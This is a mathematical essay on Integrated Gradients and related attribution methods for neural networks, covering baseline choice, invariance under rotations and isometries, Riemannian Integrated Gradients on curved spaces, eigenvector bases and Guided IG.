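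| Method | Same heatmap after subtracting 1? | Same heatmap after the checkered shift? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | no | no |
| IG, zero baseline | no | no |
| IG, black baseline | yes | no |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, zero reference | no | no |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, PatternAttribution reference | yes | yes |

Deep Taylor Decomposition passes the output back through the layers relative to a reference point for each neuron. With a zero reference, it is equivalent to Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. PatternAttribution instead derives the reference from the covariance of the data, which a constant shift does not change. SmoothGrad averages heatmaps over noisy copies of the input, and it passed or failed along with the method that produced them.

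The black baseline passed the uniform-shift test because Kindermans and colleagues defined black as the lowest pixel value in the dataset. This value was 0 for the first network and −1 for the second, so the baseline shifted with the data. A checkered shift changes different pixels by different amounts, which a uniform baseline cannot match.

They then designed a shift from a hand-drawn cat. For one digit, they calculated the shift that would make gradient times input equal the drawing, and limited it to ±0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. Apart from PatternAttribution, every method they tested on it, including IG with either baseline, showed a cat as the explanation for the digit.

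Shifting the features can change IG's attributions if the baseline isn't shifted too. For the linear model F = 3x₁ + 2x₂ at (2, 1), IG with baseline (0, 0) gives (6, 2). Subtracting 1 from both features moves the input to (1, 0) and turns the model into 3y₁ + 2y₂ + 5. The output is still 8, but IG with baseline (0, 0) now gives (3, 0). With the baseline shifted to (−1, −1), it gives (6, 2) again.

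*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) objects that the test is unfair because the black baseline shifted with the input while the zero baseline stayed fixed. It repeated the experiment with the zero baseline shifted by the same offset, and the explanation stayed the same. IG's formula guarantees this for any constant shift, because x − x′ and the gradients along the line do not change.

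In the shifted encoding, zero means white. IG with a zero baseline therefore compared the digit with a black page for the first network and with a white page for the second, so the difference between the heatmaps is unsurprising. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* had already cited the test as evidence that many saliency methods are unreliable.

 The verdict in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) is too broad for IG, where the failure came from the choice of baseline.

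The practical warning still holds, because zero is a common default baseline and its meaning changes with the preprocessing. If a pipeline subtracts the average image, for example, a zero baseline represents that image instead of black. Moving the baseline also requires knowing the shift. Kindermans and colleagues point out that a person would notice a cat in a heatmap, but might not notice a similar manipulation of an audio or language model. They suggest normalising the data to cancel the shift, but acknowledge that this would not protect against every transformation.

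### Rotations

Keep the model F = 3x₁ + 2x₂ at (2, 1) with baseline (0, 0), where IG gives (6, 2), and rotate the plane anticlockwise by 45 degrees. The baseline stays where it is. The input moves to (1/√2, 3/√2), or about (0.71, 2.12), and the moved model is

G(y₁, y₂) = (y₁ + 5y₂)/√2

The output is still 8. On the old axes, IG multiplies each input coordinate by its coefficient, which gives (1/√2)·(1/√2) = 0.5 for the first axis and (3/√2)·(5/√2) = 7.5 for the second. The first axis gets a sixteenth of the credit, while the feature it replaced had three quarters.

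The formula for an arbitrary direction u gives the IG attributions along the rotated axes. The first axis has moved to u = (1/√2, 1/√2). The input's component along u is 2 and the gradient's is 3, so the attribution is 6. The second axis has moved to (−1/√2, 1/√2), where the components are 1 and 2, so the attribution is 2. The result is (6, 2), as the isometry axiom requires.

The plain gradient is an arrow, so the 45-degree rotation turns it from (3, 2) into (0.71, 3.54) without changing its length. IG's list, (6, 2), does not transform this way. Rotating it like an arrow would give about (2.83, 5.66), which matches neither reading.

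The reason is that each attribution is a product of two components. On the old axes after the rotation, the first attribution is

½ · (3 − 2) · (2 − 1) = ½ · (6 − 3 − 4 + 2) = 0.5

The 6 and 2 are the original attributions. The −3 and −4 are cross terms, each the product of one feature's coefficient and the other feature's value. The cross terms have the opposite sign for the second axis, so they cancel in the total and completeness still holds.

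Costanza and Simpson note that each choice of perpendicular axes gives a different explanation, and the differences can be large. In this example, an axis that points at the input gets all 8 and the axis perpendicular to it gets 0. Some other angles give one axis slightly more than 8 and the other slightly less than 0, even though both features and both coefficients are positive.

### Which maps preserve the list

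The cross terms also determine which maps preserve IG's list. When an invertible map multiplies the input by a matrix and adds a constant, each new feature's change is a weighted sum of the old changes, and each new gradient entry is a weighted sum of the old entries. Their product contains cross terms unless each new feature depends on just one old feature. So to preserve the list's numbers for every model, the map can only reorder, shift and rescale features and flip their signs. In the plane, the only rotations that qualify are multiples of 90 degrees.

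With the baseline moving too, the example gives these values:

| Map | Isometry? | IG on the coordinate axes | Gradient entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | (6, 2) | (3, 2) |
| swap the features | yes | (2, 6) | (2, 3) |
| flip the sign of x₁ | yes | (6, 2) | (−3, 2) |
| subtract 1 from both features | yes | (6, 2) | (3, 2) |
| rotate by 45° | yes | (0.5, 7.5) | (0.71, 3.54) |
| double x₁ | no | (6, 2) | (1.5, 2) |

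Isometry invariance and affine scale invariance both cover sign flips and shifts, but neither implies the other. The plain gradient satisfies isometry invariance but fails affine scale invariance, since doubling x₁ halves its first entry. The path method that always raises the first feature before the second satisfies affine scale invariance, because its path keeps the same shape in any units, but it fails isometry invariance when the two features are swapped.

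## Integrated Gradients on a curved space

IG needs a straight line from baseline to input and directions that stay the same along it, but a sphere has neither. Costanza and Simpson therefore extended IG to Riemannian manifolds, which are smooth spaces with a metric, and called the method Riemannian Integrated Gradients (RIG). RIG follows a shortest geodesic instead of a straight line and uses parallel transport to carry the reported direction along it.

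### Building the method

Path methods in flat space already have a version for arbitrary directions. Simpson, Costanza and colleagues (2024), in *Tangentially Aligned Integrated Gradients for User-Friendly Explanations*, write the attribution of an arrow u of length 1 along a path γ as

∫ ⟨∇F(γ(t)), u⟩ · ⟨γ′(t), u⟩ dt

At each moment, this multiplies the model's slope along u by the speed of the path along u.

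On a sphere the formula is incomplete, because u is an arrow at one point and the path passes through many. Costanza and Simpson ask the user for an arrow at the input only, and use parallel transport to get the arrows at the other points. *Geodesic Causal Forests* (2026), which estimates treatment effects for data in curved spaces, also uses parallel transport and states that it preserves the lengths of arrows and their inner products with each other. So if several arrows of length 1 are at right angles to each other at the input, they remain so at every point of the path.

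The construction has four steps:

1. Take an input p and a baseline o, and let γ be a shortest geodesic with γ(0) = p and γ(1) = o.
2. Take an arrow u at p, and write Pₜu for the arrow that it becomes at γ(t).
3. Write dF(a) for the rate at which the output changes along an arrow a. For any two arrows u and v at p, let α(u, v) = −∫₀¹ dF(Pₜu) · g(Pₜv, γ′(t)) dt.
4. The attribution of u is RIG(p, u, F) = α(u, u).

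Most authors run the path from baseline to input. Costanza and Simpson run it the other way, and the minus sign compensates.

They call α the path attribution form. It is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of its two arrows. The arrow u selects a slope and the arrow v selects a movement. An attribution uses the same arrow for both, so it may seem odd to allow two, but the mixed values contain information that IG's list leaves out. For the earlier example F = 3x₁ + 2x₂ at (2, 1), with baseline (0, 0), the form has four values on the coordinate axes:

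| | movement along x₁ | movement along x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| slope along x₁ | 6 | 3 |
| slope along x₂ | 4 | 2 |

IG's list is the diagonal, (6, 2). The 3 and the 4 are the cross terms that appeared when the plane turned by 45 degrees. All four values together determine the attribution of every direction, but the list alone does not.

RIG needs a shortest geodesic from p to o to exist, so Costanza and Simpson assume that the space is connected and compact, which roughly means that it is in one piece, finite in extent and has no missing points. This includes the sphere but excludes flat space, where they prove a theorem about RIG, and the hyperbolic plane, which they mention as a motivation for the method. They could easily include both by relaxing the assumption, because the Hopf-Rinow theorem they rely on also covers infinite spaces in which every geodesic can continue forever, a condition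 that both spaces meet. The theorem does not guarantee that the shortest geodesic is unique, so someone still has to choose which one RIG uses between opposite points of a sphere.

### Three proofs

In flat space, RIG is IG. Geodesics are straight lines there, and transport leaves every arrow as it is, so Pₜu = u. The velocity γ′(t) is always o − p. The second factor in the integral is therefore the constant ⟨u, o − p⟩, which we can take outside. With the minus sign it becomes ⟨p − o, u⟩, and what remains is the average of ⟨∇F, u⟩ along the line. This is IG's formula with p as the input and o as the baseline. (The preprint gives the velocity with the wrong sign at one point, but its final formula is right.)

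Completeness holds for any orthonormal basis at p, that is, any full set of perpendicular arrows u₁, …, uₙ of length 1. Transport keeps the basis orthonormal, so at every point of the path the velocity is the sum of its components along the transported arrows:

γ′(t) = Σᵢ g(Pₜuᵢ, γ′(t)) · Pₜuᵢ

Applying dF to both sides shows that the integrands of the n attributions sum to dF(γ′(t)), the rate at which the output changes along the path. As in flat space, integrating this rate from p to o gives F(o) − F(p), which depends only on the two endpoints. With the minus sign, the attributions therefore sum to F(p) − F(o).

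For isometry invariance, replace p, u, v, F and γ by s(p), ds(u), ds(v), F∘s⁻¹ and the moved path s∘γ. The integrand stays the same at every t, for these reasons:

1. An isometry commutes with parallel transport, so transporting ds(u) along s∘γ gives ds(Pₜu).
2. The moved model changes along ds(Pₜu) at the rate at which F changes along Pₜu, by the chain rule.
3. The velocity of the moved path is ds(γ′(t)). An isometry preserves inner products, so g(ds(Pₜv), ds(γ′(t))) = g(Pₜv, γ′(t)).

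This argument also works for any smooth path, provided the isometry moves the path along with everything else. The geodesic matters because RIG must construct the moved path from only the new input and the new baseline. An isometry maps shortest geodesics to shortest geodesics, so if the baseline moves with the input, s∘γ is a path that RIG's rule allows.

### A quarter of the equator

This example uses a globe of radius 1 centred at the origin, with the north pole at (0, 0, 1). The baseline o = (1, 0, 0) and the input p = (0, 1, 0) are on the equator, at longitudes 0° and 90° east. The model F = y + z outputs 0 at o and 1 at p, so the attributions must sum to 1.

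The shortest geodesic between the two points is a quarter of the equator, with length π/2. A transported arrow keeps its angle to the direction of travel, so along the equator east stays east and north stays north. The two slopes are easy to find:

- At longitude φ, y equals sin φ and z equals 0. The slope towards the east is therefore cos φ, which averages 2/π, or about 0.64, over the quarter circle.
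- A small step north from the equator raises z and barely changes y, so the slope towards the north is 1 all the way.

The path from o to p runs π/2 east and never moves north. East therefore gets an attribution of π/2 × 2/π = 1, and north gets 0, even though the model's slope is steeper to the north.

Now turn the two reported directions by 45 degrees. An arrow with an eastward part a and a northward part b has a change of (π/2)a and an average slope of (2/π)a + b, so its attribution is

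a² + (π/2)ab

For north-east, a and b are both 1/√2, which gives ½(1 + π/2), or about 1.285. For north-west, a is negative, which gives ½(1 − π/2), or about −0.285. The two values still sum to 1.

Ordinary IG, applied in the three-dimensional space around the globe, integrates along the straight line through the interior and returns (0, 1, 0) for the x, y and z axes, giving all the credit to y. But at p the y axis points straight out of the globe, so a point on the surface cannot move in that direction. Integrating along the equator instead, with the same axes, gives (0, 1, 0) again, so the reported directions have to follow the surface as well as the path.

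Simpson and colleagues measure how well an explanation fits a surface by the share of the explanation's squared length that lies along the surface at the input. IG's explanation here scores 0 out of 1. They cite evidence from Bordt and colleagues that, for images, the part of an explanation along the data surface shows meaningful features, while the perpendicular part looks more like noise. Simpson and colleagues search for a baseline that raises the score. RIG doesn't need this search because it uses only arrows that lie along the surface.

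Rotating the globe by a quarter turn about the x axis moves p to the north pole and leaves the baseline, which is on the axis, in place. The moved model is z − y, and the path now runs up the meridian at longitude 0. North-east is undefined at the pole, but the rotation carries the old north-east arrow to one that points down the meridian at 135° west. The slope along the path again averages 2/π and the sideways slope is again 1, so this arrow gets 1.285, as before, which is what the isometry axiom requires.

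The example also shows that sensitivity, one of the standard axioms, is ambiguous on a curved space. Costanza and Simpson state it as the requirement that a direction along which the model's slope is zero gets zero attribution. In flat space this naturally means that the slope is zero everywhere. On the sphere, u is an arrow at p, where the slope towards the east is cos 90° = 0, yet east gets all the attribution. RIG satisfies the axiom only if "zero slope" means zero along the transported arrow at every point on the path.

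### Which directions to report

In flat space, the features supply a default set of directions, but a curved space usually has none. On the globe the same model, input and baseline give all of these:

| Directions at p | Attributions |
|---|---|
| east, north | 1, 0 |
| north-east, north-west | 1.285, −0.285 |
| 16.2° south of east, 16.2° east of north | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 28.8° north of east, 28.8° west of north | 1.431, −0.431 |

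With an unlucky or motivated choice of basis, one could report an even split or a strong conflict between two directions. Isometry invariance does not help to choose among these rows, because it requires only that each row stay the same when the globe turns, and they all do.

Costanza and Simpson propose the basis in the last row. They first symmetrise the form by averaging α(u, v) with α(v, u), which leaves every attribution α(u, u) unchanged. For the globe, in the basis of east and north, this gives the matrix

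| | east | north |
|---|---|---|
| east | 1 | π/4 |
| north | π/4 | 0 |

An eigenvector of a matrix is an arrow that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. If we use them as the basis, the cross terms vanish and the attributions equal the eigenvalues. Here the eigenvalues solve λ² − λ − π²/16 = 0, which gives about 1.431 and −0.431.

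Costanza and Simpson also prove that no direction can have an attribution larger in magnitude than the largest eigenvalue. By a standard fact about symmetric matrices, every attribution in fact lies between the lowest and highest eigenvalues. The eigenvector basis therefore contains the directions with the highest and lowest possible attributions.

Isometries don't change the eigenvalues because they don't change the form. If u₁, …, uₙ are the eigenvectors at p, the form has the same value on each pair of the moved vectors ds(u₁), …, ds(uₙ) as on the corresponding pair of originals. The moved vectors are therefore the eigenvectors at s(p), with the same eigenvalues. Two people who describe the same globe in different coordinates will both get 1.431 and −0.431.

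### At most two nonzero eigenvalues

On a space with hundreds of dimensions, one might expect hundreds of eigenvalues worth reading. There are never more than two. Costanza and Simpson do not state this, but it follows quickly from their definitions:

1. A geodesic does not turn relative to the space, so parallel transport carries its velocity at p to its velocity at every later point. In symbols, γ′(t) = Pₜγ′(0).
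2. Transport preserves inner products, so g(Pₜv, γ′(t)) = g(v, γ′(0)). This number is the same for every t and can leave the integral.
3. Let w = −γ′(0). This arrow at p points directly away from the baseline along the geodesic, and its length is the distance from o to p.
4. Transport the gradient at each point of the path back to p, and let m be the average of the results. The form is then α(u, v) = g(m, u) · g(w, v).

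So RIG gives a direction u the attribution g(w, u) · g(m, u), a change multiplied by an average slope. This is IG's formula with w in place of x − x′. RIG also needs less computation than it appears to, since w and m together determine the attribution of every direction at p.

The formula in step 4 makes the table of values of α a multiplication table, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. Such a form has rank one. Symmetrising it can raise the rank to two but no further, because an arrow perpendicular to both w and m gives zero with everything. The two remaining eigenvectors lie in the plane of w and m and bisect the angles between them. Their eigenvalues are

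½( F(p) − F(o) + |w||m| ) and ½( F(p) − F(o) − |w||m| )

where |w| and |m| are the lengths of the arrows. The output difference appears because g(w, m) equals F(p) − F(o), by completeness. On the globe |w| is π/2 and |m| is about 1.185, so their product is about 1.862 and the eigenvalues come out as before. The arrow w points east and m points 57.5° north of east, and the top eigenvector is halfway between them.

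This requires the path to be a geodesic. For the flat product model x₁x₂, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives ½ for all four values of the form, with eigenvalues 1 and 0. If we raise x₁ first and then x₂, the diagonal values are 0 and 1 and the off-diagonal values are ½. This matrix has rank two even before symmetrising, and its eigenvalues are about 1.207 and −0.207. In higher dimensions, a path with more bends can produce more nonzero eigenvalues.

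### What the eigenvectors buy and what they cost

The eigenvector basis comes from the model, the input, the baseline and the metric, so no one has to choose the axes. This is an advantage in a space without natural coordinates, and other bases seem harder to justify.

This approach has a serious drawback, though, which follows mostly from the formula for the two eigenvalues. They depend only on the change in output and on the product of |w|, the distance to the baseline, and |m|, the size of the average gradient. Only the eigenvectors show *which* aspects of the input matter. For a 28 by 28 image in flat space, a user who asks which pixels mattered therefore receives two numbers and two pictures of 784 pixels each. The pictures are the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues. One is the sum and the other the difference of the change from the baseline and the average gradient, after each has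 been scaled to length 1.

The other 782 directions all have eigenvalue zero, and any orthonormal basis for them works equally well. If the average gradient is parallel or antiparallel to w, only one eigenvalue is nonzero, and the basis can be chosen freely in the other 783 dimensions.

The eigenvector basis also almost always gives a negative attribution. When the output rises from baseline to input, the lower eigenvalue is zero if w and m point the same way and negative otherwise. For the model F = x₁ at (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), IG gives (1, 0), which is hard to dispute. The eigenvalues are about 1.207 and −0.207, so the eigenvector basis shows one direction working against the output, even though the model only copies its first feature. For the model 3x₁ + 2x₂ at (2, 1), the eigenvalues are about 8.03 and −0.03. The same small excess over 8 appeared at certain angles when the plane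 turned.

The same example violates linearity, one of the standard axioms. The model F = x₂ has the same two eigenvalues at (1, 1) as F = x₁. Adding the two models' corresponding eigenvalues gives 2.414 and −0.414, but the eigenvalues of x₁ + x₂ are 2 and 0. RIG is linear in the model when the directions are fixed, but not when they depend on the model. Completeness still holds because it doesn't depend on the basis.

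*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) had already used a very similar basis in flat space, and it suggests a way around some of these drawbacks. It computes the eigenvectors of the average of acᵀ + caᵀ over many examples, where a is the activations at a hidden layer of an image network and c is a vector that describes how the model responds to them. With IG and a zero baseline, a corresponds to w and c to m, so for a single example the matrix is twice the symmetrised form.

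Chormai and colleagues average over 10,000 activation vectors per class, taken from 20 positions in each of 500 images. A sum of many rank-two matrices can have any rank, so averaging allows more than two useful directions, and the directions are the same for every image of the class. The researchers also trace the credit of each direction back to the pixels, so a viewer can see what the direction responds to and name it afterwards. For a network's "basketball" output, a related method of theirs found four groups of directions whose heatmaps highlighted the court, the players' outfits, the faces and the ball.

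Their experiments kept only the top eigenvector, traced its credit to the pixels, and then removed patches of the image from most to least relevant. A good explanation makes the network's score drop early, so a lower area under the curve is better. On one version of the network VGG16, the area was 5.36 for the top eigenvector, 7.92 for the main direction of variation in the activations, which ignores the model's response, and 9.28 for a random direction. The top eigenvector beat these alternatives in all six settings. It beat the full explanation, which isn't restricted to one direction, in two settings and lost to it in four. These tests used Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and Shapley values, not IG, so they support the general idea of eigenvector directions more than RIG in particular.

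Averaging the forms on a curved space would first require transporting them to a common point, because the forms for different inputs belong to different points. The result of the transport depends on the route.

### The missing experiments

Costanza and Simpson report no experiments and leave them to future work. As of late 2026, nobody else seems to have published a test of RIG, though several papers have tested methods that share part of it.

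Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) introduced the closest method, Manifold Integrated Gradients, a year before RIG. They train a generative model on photographs of pets or flowers, compute a geodesic on the surface formed by the images it can produce, and integrate the classifier's gradient along that curve. The result is one number per pixel, so they don't need parallel transport. On the pet photographs, the largest change in the explanation under a small change to the input was 0.17, compared with 0.87 for IG. Attacks that alter a photograph so that its heatmap imitates another heatmap were also less effective.

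That is encouraging for geodesic paths, but the attacks targeted IG's straight line, which gave an advantage to a method with a different path. The main numerical comparisons also leave out a method that follows a straight line in the generative model's internal space, even though it produced a similar heatmap for one of the photographs. Some of the gain may therefore come from staying close to realistic images rather than from the curvature. Neither result is evidence for or against the transported directions, which distinguish RIG from related methods.

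Two later methods also combine geodesics with fixed pixel axes. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) derives the geodesic from the model's gradients. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) uses a sphere. A classifier's probabilities sum to 1, so their square roots are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1. The method draws a great-circle arc from the model's prediction to the point where all classes are equally likely, searches for a series of images whose predictions roughly follow the arc, and integrates the pixel gradients along that series. Across six image classifiers, it clearly improved one quality measure and was competitive on the others. Martino and Tschiatschek compare it with other geometric methods, but not with RIG.

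*Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Simpson, Millar and colleagues, 2025), co-written by one of RIG's inventors, describes RIG as earlier work and tests a different method. This method adds up attributions along all the shortest paths between two nodes of a graph. On four synthetic and three real datasets, it mostly outperformed IG at finding the nodes that mattered. These results do not test RIG, because a graph has no tangent directions to transport.

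Hyperbolic neural networks seem the natural place to try IG on a curved space, because they compute in a negatively curved one. *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution methods on such networks for handwritten digits, brain recordings and small photographs. For the digits, its version of IG followed a straight line in pixel space from a black image, in 512 steps. This choice is defensible because the curvature of these networks is in their hidden layers, while the images are in flat space.

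## Why the baseline and the path must move too

Costanza and Simpson conclude that every path method satisfies isometry invariance, in both flat and curved spaces. Their proof moves the path γ with the isometry s, so the path's end moves from the baseline o to s(o). But they define RIG with a fixed baseline, so at the new input s(p) the method integrates along a path that still ends at o. The two paths are different unless s leaves the baseline in place.

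### The conflict over a fixed baseline

Costanza and Simpson do not discuss this mismatch, but it follows from completeness that it matters:

1. At p, the attributions for F sum to F(p) − F(o).
2. At s(p), the model is F∘s⁻¹ and the baseline is still o. The attributions now sum to F(s⁻¹(s(p))) − F(s⁻¹(o)), which is F(p) − F(s⁻¹(o)).
3. The axiom requires every attribution to stay the same, so the sums must agree and F(s⁻¹(o)) must equal F(o).

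If s moves the baseline, some model has different outputs at o and s⁻¹(o). So no complete method with a fixed baseline can satisfy the axiom for s, whatever path it follows. The plain gradient avoids the problem because it has no baseline and isn't complete.

In the earlier globe example, o = (1, 0, 0), p = (0, 1, 0) and F = y + z, and east gets 1 while north gets 0. If we turn the globe 45 degrees eastwards about the z axis but keep the baseline fixed, the path from baseline to input covers 135 degrees of the equator instead of 90. This has the same effect as leaving the globe alone and moving the baseline 45 degrees west to s⁻¹(o), where F is −0.707. The attributions therefore sum to 1.707 instead of 1. East gets all of it, and north-east rises from 1.285 to 2.03.

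The attributions can also be wrong when their total is correct. After a half turn about the same axis, s⁻¹(o) is (−1, 0, 0), where F is 0, as it is at o, so the attributions still sum to 1. East and north still get 1 and 0. But the path now reaches the input from the other side, which swaps the values for the diagonal directions, so north-east gets −0.285 and north-west gets 1.285.

### Two repairs

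One repair is to make the baseline an argument of the method and move it with everything else:

A( s(p), s(o), ds(u), F∘s⁻¹ ) = A( p, o, u, F )

Costanza and Simpson's proof then works for RIG wherever the shortest geodesic is unique. Moving the baseline has precedent. Simpson, Costanza and colleagues had already defined attribution methods with the baseline as an argument. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* defines affine scale invariance so that the baseline moves too. The baseline also moves in a symmetry result by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*.

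If a rule supplies the baseline, that baseline must also move with the isometry. Sarpong and Commey list the all-zero input, the average of the data and a blurred copy of the input among the common baselines. The all-zero input fails for shifts, as the constant-shift test showed. The average passes for every isometry of flat space, provided one recomputes it from the moved data. A blurred copy passes if the isometry rotates the picture by 90 degrees, but fails if it scrambles the pixels, because blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours.

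A baseline can pass this test and still be a poor choice, and the choice makes a large difference. Kim and colleagues tested IG on 500 photographs and found that it scored 0.156 on a measure of explanation quality with a zero baseline, 0.272 with the average and 0.304 with a blurred copy.

The other repair keeps the baseline fixed and requires the axiom only for isometries with s(o) = o. On the globe, these are the rotations about the axis through o and the reflections in planes that contain this axis. In flat space with a zero baseline, they are the rotations and reflections that fix the origin, including all swaps of features, but not shifts. This version is weaker because it relates the explanations of two inputs only if the inputs are equally far from the baseline, and it never relates explanations with different baselines. It suits cases where the baseline has a meaning of its own, such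 as a black image. Otherwise the first repair seems better, since it implies the second.

On a sphere, one could also keep the published axiom unchanged and average RIG over baselines spread uniformly across the surface. Isometries preserve the uniform distribution, so the average satisfies the axiom for all of them. But for F = y + z, it gives every direction at p an attribution of ½, because the baselines on all sides of p average out. This option isn't available in flat space, which has no uniform distribution.

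### Which paths follow an isometry

Even when the baseline moves, the claim about all path methods holds only if each method also chooses the moved path s∘γ for the new endpoints. The method that always raises the first feature first does not do this when the features are swapped.

Suppose the rule for choosing a path uses only the two endpoints and the metric. An isometry preserves everything the rule uses, so the condition holds. Such a rule can choose few paths. If an isometry s fixes both endpoints, p and o, the rule must still return the same path γ. It must also return s∘γ, so s must fix every point of γ.

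In the plane, the reflection in the line through o and p fixes only the points on that line, so the path can't leave it. In higher dimensions, the rotations and reflections that fix the line have the same effect. The path could still overshoot the input and come back, but the contributions from the stretches it retraces cancel, so the result is IG. The bent path with the exponents meets the requirement for permutations, sign flips and shifts, but not for all isometries, because its shape depends on the coordinate axes.

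On a sphere, the reflection in the plane through o, p and the centre fixes the great circle through the two points. The path must stay on this circle, but it can go either way round. On the globe, the long way from o to p runs 270 degrees west. East and north still get 1 and 0, but north-east gets −1.86 instead of 1.285. Always taking the short arc and always taking the long arc both satisfy the axiom, so RIG's use of the short arc is a separate assumption. It is sensible because only the short arc shrinks to zero length as the input approaches the baseline.

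If the input is opposite the baseline, no path meets the requirement. Every rotation about the axis through the two points fixes both of them and moves every other point of the sphere, so the path would have to consist of only its endpoints.

This obstacle also appears in motion planning, which studies rules that give a robot a route from any start to any goal. *Equivariant topological complexities* (2024) shows that if the points fixed by some group of symmetries are not all connected to each other, one can't even divide the pairs of endpoints into finitely many classes and use a continuous symmetric rule for each.

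The difficulty remains even if we give up symmetry. According to *Topological complexity of motion planning*, the shortest-arc rule on a circle is continuous for all pairs of points except opposite ones, and it cannot be extended continuously to those. *Symmetric Motion Planning* adds that a continuous rule for all pairs exists only on a contractible space, one that can shrink to a point within itself. Flat space is contractible but a sphere is not, so any path rule on a sphere is discontinuous for some pairs of points.

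An input will rarely lie exactly opposite the baseline, but it may lie close to that point. With the same o and F, RIG gives north-east an attribution of 1.57 for an input on the equator at 179° east and −1.57 for one at 179° west, although the two inputs are two degrees apart. Averaging over all the meridians would make the explanation at the opposite point invariant, but attributions would still jump between inputs on either side of it.

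### Apollo Research's coordinate-consistency axiom

The argument for the straight line applies only to methods that use one path. An average over several paths can satisfy isometry invariance even if none of them does so alone. In the plane, one such average uses a semicircle from baseline to input and its mirror image across the line between them. Every isometry maps such a pair to another such pair, so the average is invariant. For the model F = −x₁x₂² at (1, 0), with baseline (0, 0), this average gives (−⅙, ⅙). IG gives (0, 0), which is more sensible, since neither the output nor x₂ changes.

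An argument from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also covers averages. Apollo wanted to measure how strongly the features in one layer of a network influence those in the next. Because a layer's activations form a vector, which can be described in any coordinates, Apollo adds a fifth axiom, consistency under coordinate transformations, to the standard four. If the activation vector lies along the first axis of some orthonormal coordinate system, the first component must get the full attribution and the others must get zero. Apollo reasons that components with value zero aren't active and so can't influence anything.

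The proof sketch starts from Friedman's theorem, which Apollo interprets as limiting the possible methods to weighted averages of monotone paths. It then uses a function for which every monotone path except the straight line gives some inactive component positive credit. No monotone path gives that component negative credit, so the positive credit can't cancel in the average, and all the weight must be on the straight line.

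The model −x₁x₂² shows how this can work when we replace x₁ with y₁, the distance along the activation vector, and x₂ with y₂, the distance to the side. Integration by parts then gives the sideways direction an attribution of ∫ y₂² dy₁, which is positive for every monotone path that leaves the line. Baseline Shapley from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives the sideways direction 0.236 for both orders of raising the features, and therefore on average, but the axiom requires 0.

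However, the argument needs more than its five axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* obtains averages of monotone paths only by adding the sign condition described earlier, an axiom Apollo does not list. The proof also needs the paths to be the same in both coordinate systems. If one instead reruns Baseline Shapley from scratch in the new coordinates, only the first component changes, so that component gets all the credit and the method passes.

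Even with these assumptions, the argument does not determine which baseline to use. Apollo measures activations relative to the baseline, so its coordinate changes leave the baseline fixed, as in the second repair. Apollo acknowledges that it has no principled way to choose one. With the average activation as the baseline, the attributions would not add up across layers, because a layer's average output usually differs from its output at the average input. A zero baseline can have the same problem, because some layers map zero to a nonzero output.

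*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024), the work for which Apollo needed the method, uses zero as the baseline. It rewrites the network so that every layer maps zero to zero, by folding the biases, the constants that each layer adds, into the activations. The attributions then add up correctly, but the baseline represents a network with its biases switched off, which never occurs in use. A commenter on Apollo's post rejects completeness altogether and sees no reason to care about the gradient at the baseline.

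### Paths that use more than the metric

Some methods choose their paths using information that an isometry can change. Kim and colleagues treat the difference between input and baseline as a table of pixel values and split it into components with a singular value decomposition, which ranks patterns of rows and columns by size. Their path adds the largest patterns first. They prove that if quarter turns and reflections of the picture do not change the model's output, the heatmap rotates or reflects with the picture.

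Scrambling the pixels is also an isometry, but it can change the patterns. For example, suppose a two-by-two picture has one pixel of value 2, one of value 1, and two black pixels. The baseline is black, and the model multiplies the values of the two bright pixels. If the bright pixels are diagonally opposite, they form separate patterns, and the method's default settings give them about 0.06 and 1.94. If we move one into the other's row and change the model to match, they form a single pattern. The path is then straight, and each bright pixel gets 1.

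Other paths depend on the model. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) designed *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Guided IG) to avoid regions where steep gradients on irrelevant pixels add noise to the heatmap. Each step moves only the pixels with the smallest gradient entries in absolute value, chosen from those that have not yet reached their final values.

The endpoint argument does not apply to such a method. A reflection that fixes both endpoints usually changes the model from F to F∘s⁻¹, and the path may change as well. If γ(p, o, F) is the path that the method chooses, the condition becomes

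γ( s(p), s(o), F∘s⁻¹ ) = s∘γ( p, o, F )

If the model is reflected, its path must be reflected too. The path has to stay in place only if the reflection also leaves the model unchanged. Kapishnikov and colleagues make a similar point about the claim that only IG preserves symmetry. That claim is about a path that must work for every model, but they need a path only for the model at hand. They prove that Guided IG gives equal credit to interchangeable features with equal values. Such features have equal gradient entries, so the method moves both or neither.

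Apollo's argument also does not apply to Guided IG, because Guided IG is not linear in the model. Take the product model x₁x₂ with baseline (1, 0) and input (2, 1). The gradient at the baseline is (0, 1), so Guided IG raises x₁ first and gives the attribution (0, 2). For the model 10x₁, it gives (10, 0). For the sum of the two models, x₂ has the smaller gradient entry and moves first, so the attribution is (11, 1) instead of (10, 2), the sum of the separate attributions.

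Reordering the features, flipping their signs or shifting them does not affect which gradient entries are smallest, so Guided IG meets the condition for these isometries. It fails for most rotations. If we rotate the product model, its input and its baseline by 45 degrees about the origin, the input and baseline differ only in the second coordinate, so Guided IG can move only in a straight line. Along the rotated directions, it then gives IG's values, (½, 1½), instead of (0, 2). Guided IG could pass if it were allowed to step along the rotated directions, but then its path would depend on which directions the user asks about.

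For images, where each axis is a pixel, this failure may not matter much. With one ImageNet classifier, Guided IG scored 0.712 for locating the labelled object, against 0.655 for IG. On retinal photographs, Guided IG scored only 0.619, against 0.833 for IG, but it reached 0.863 after Kapishnikov and colleagues forced its path to cross the straight line at 20 points.

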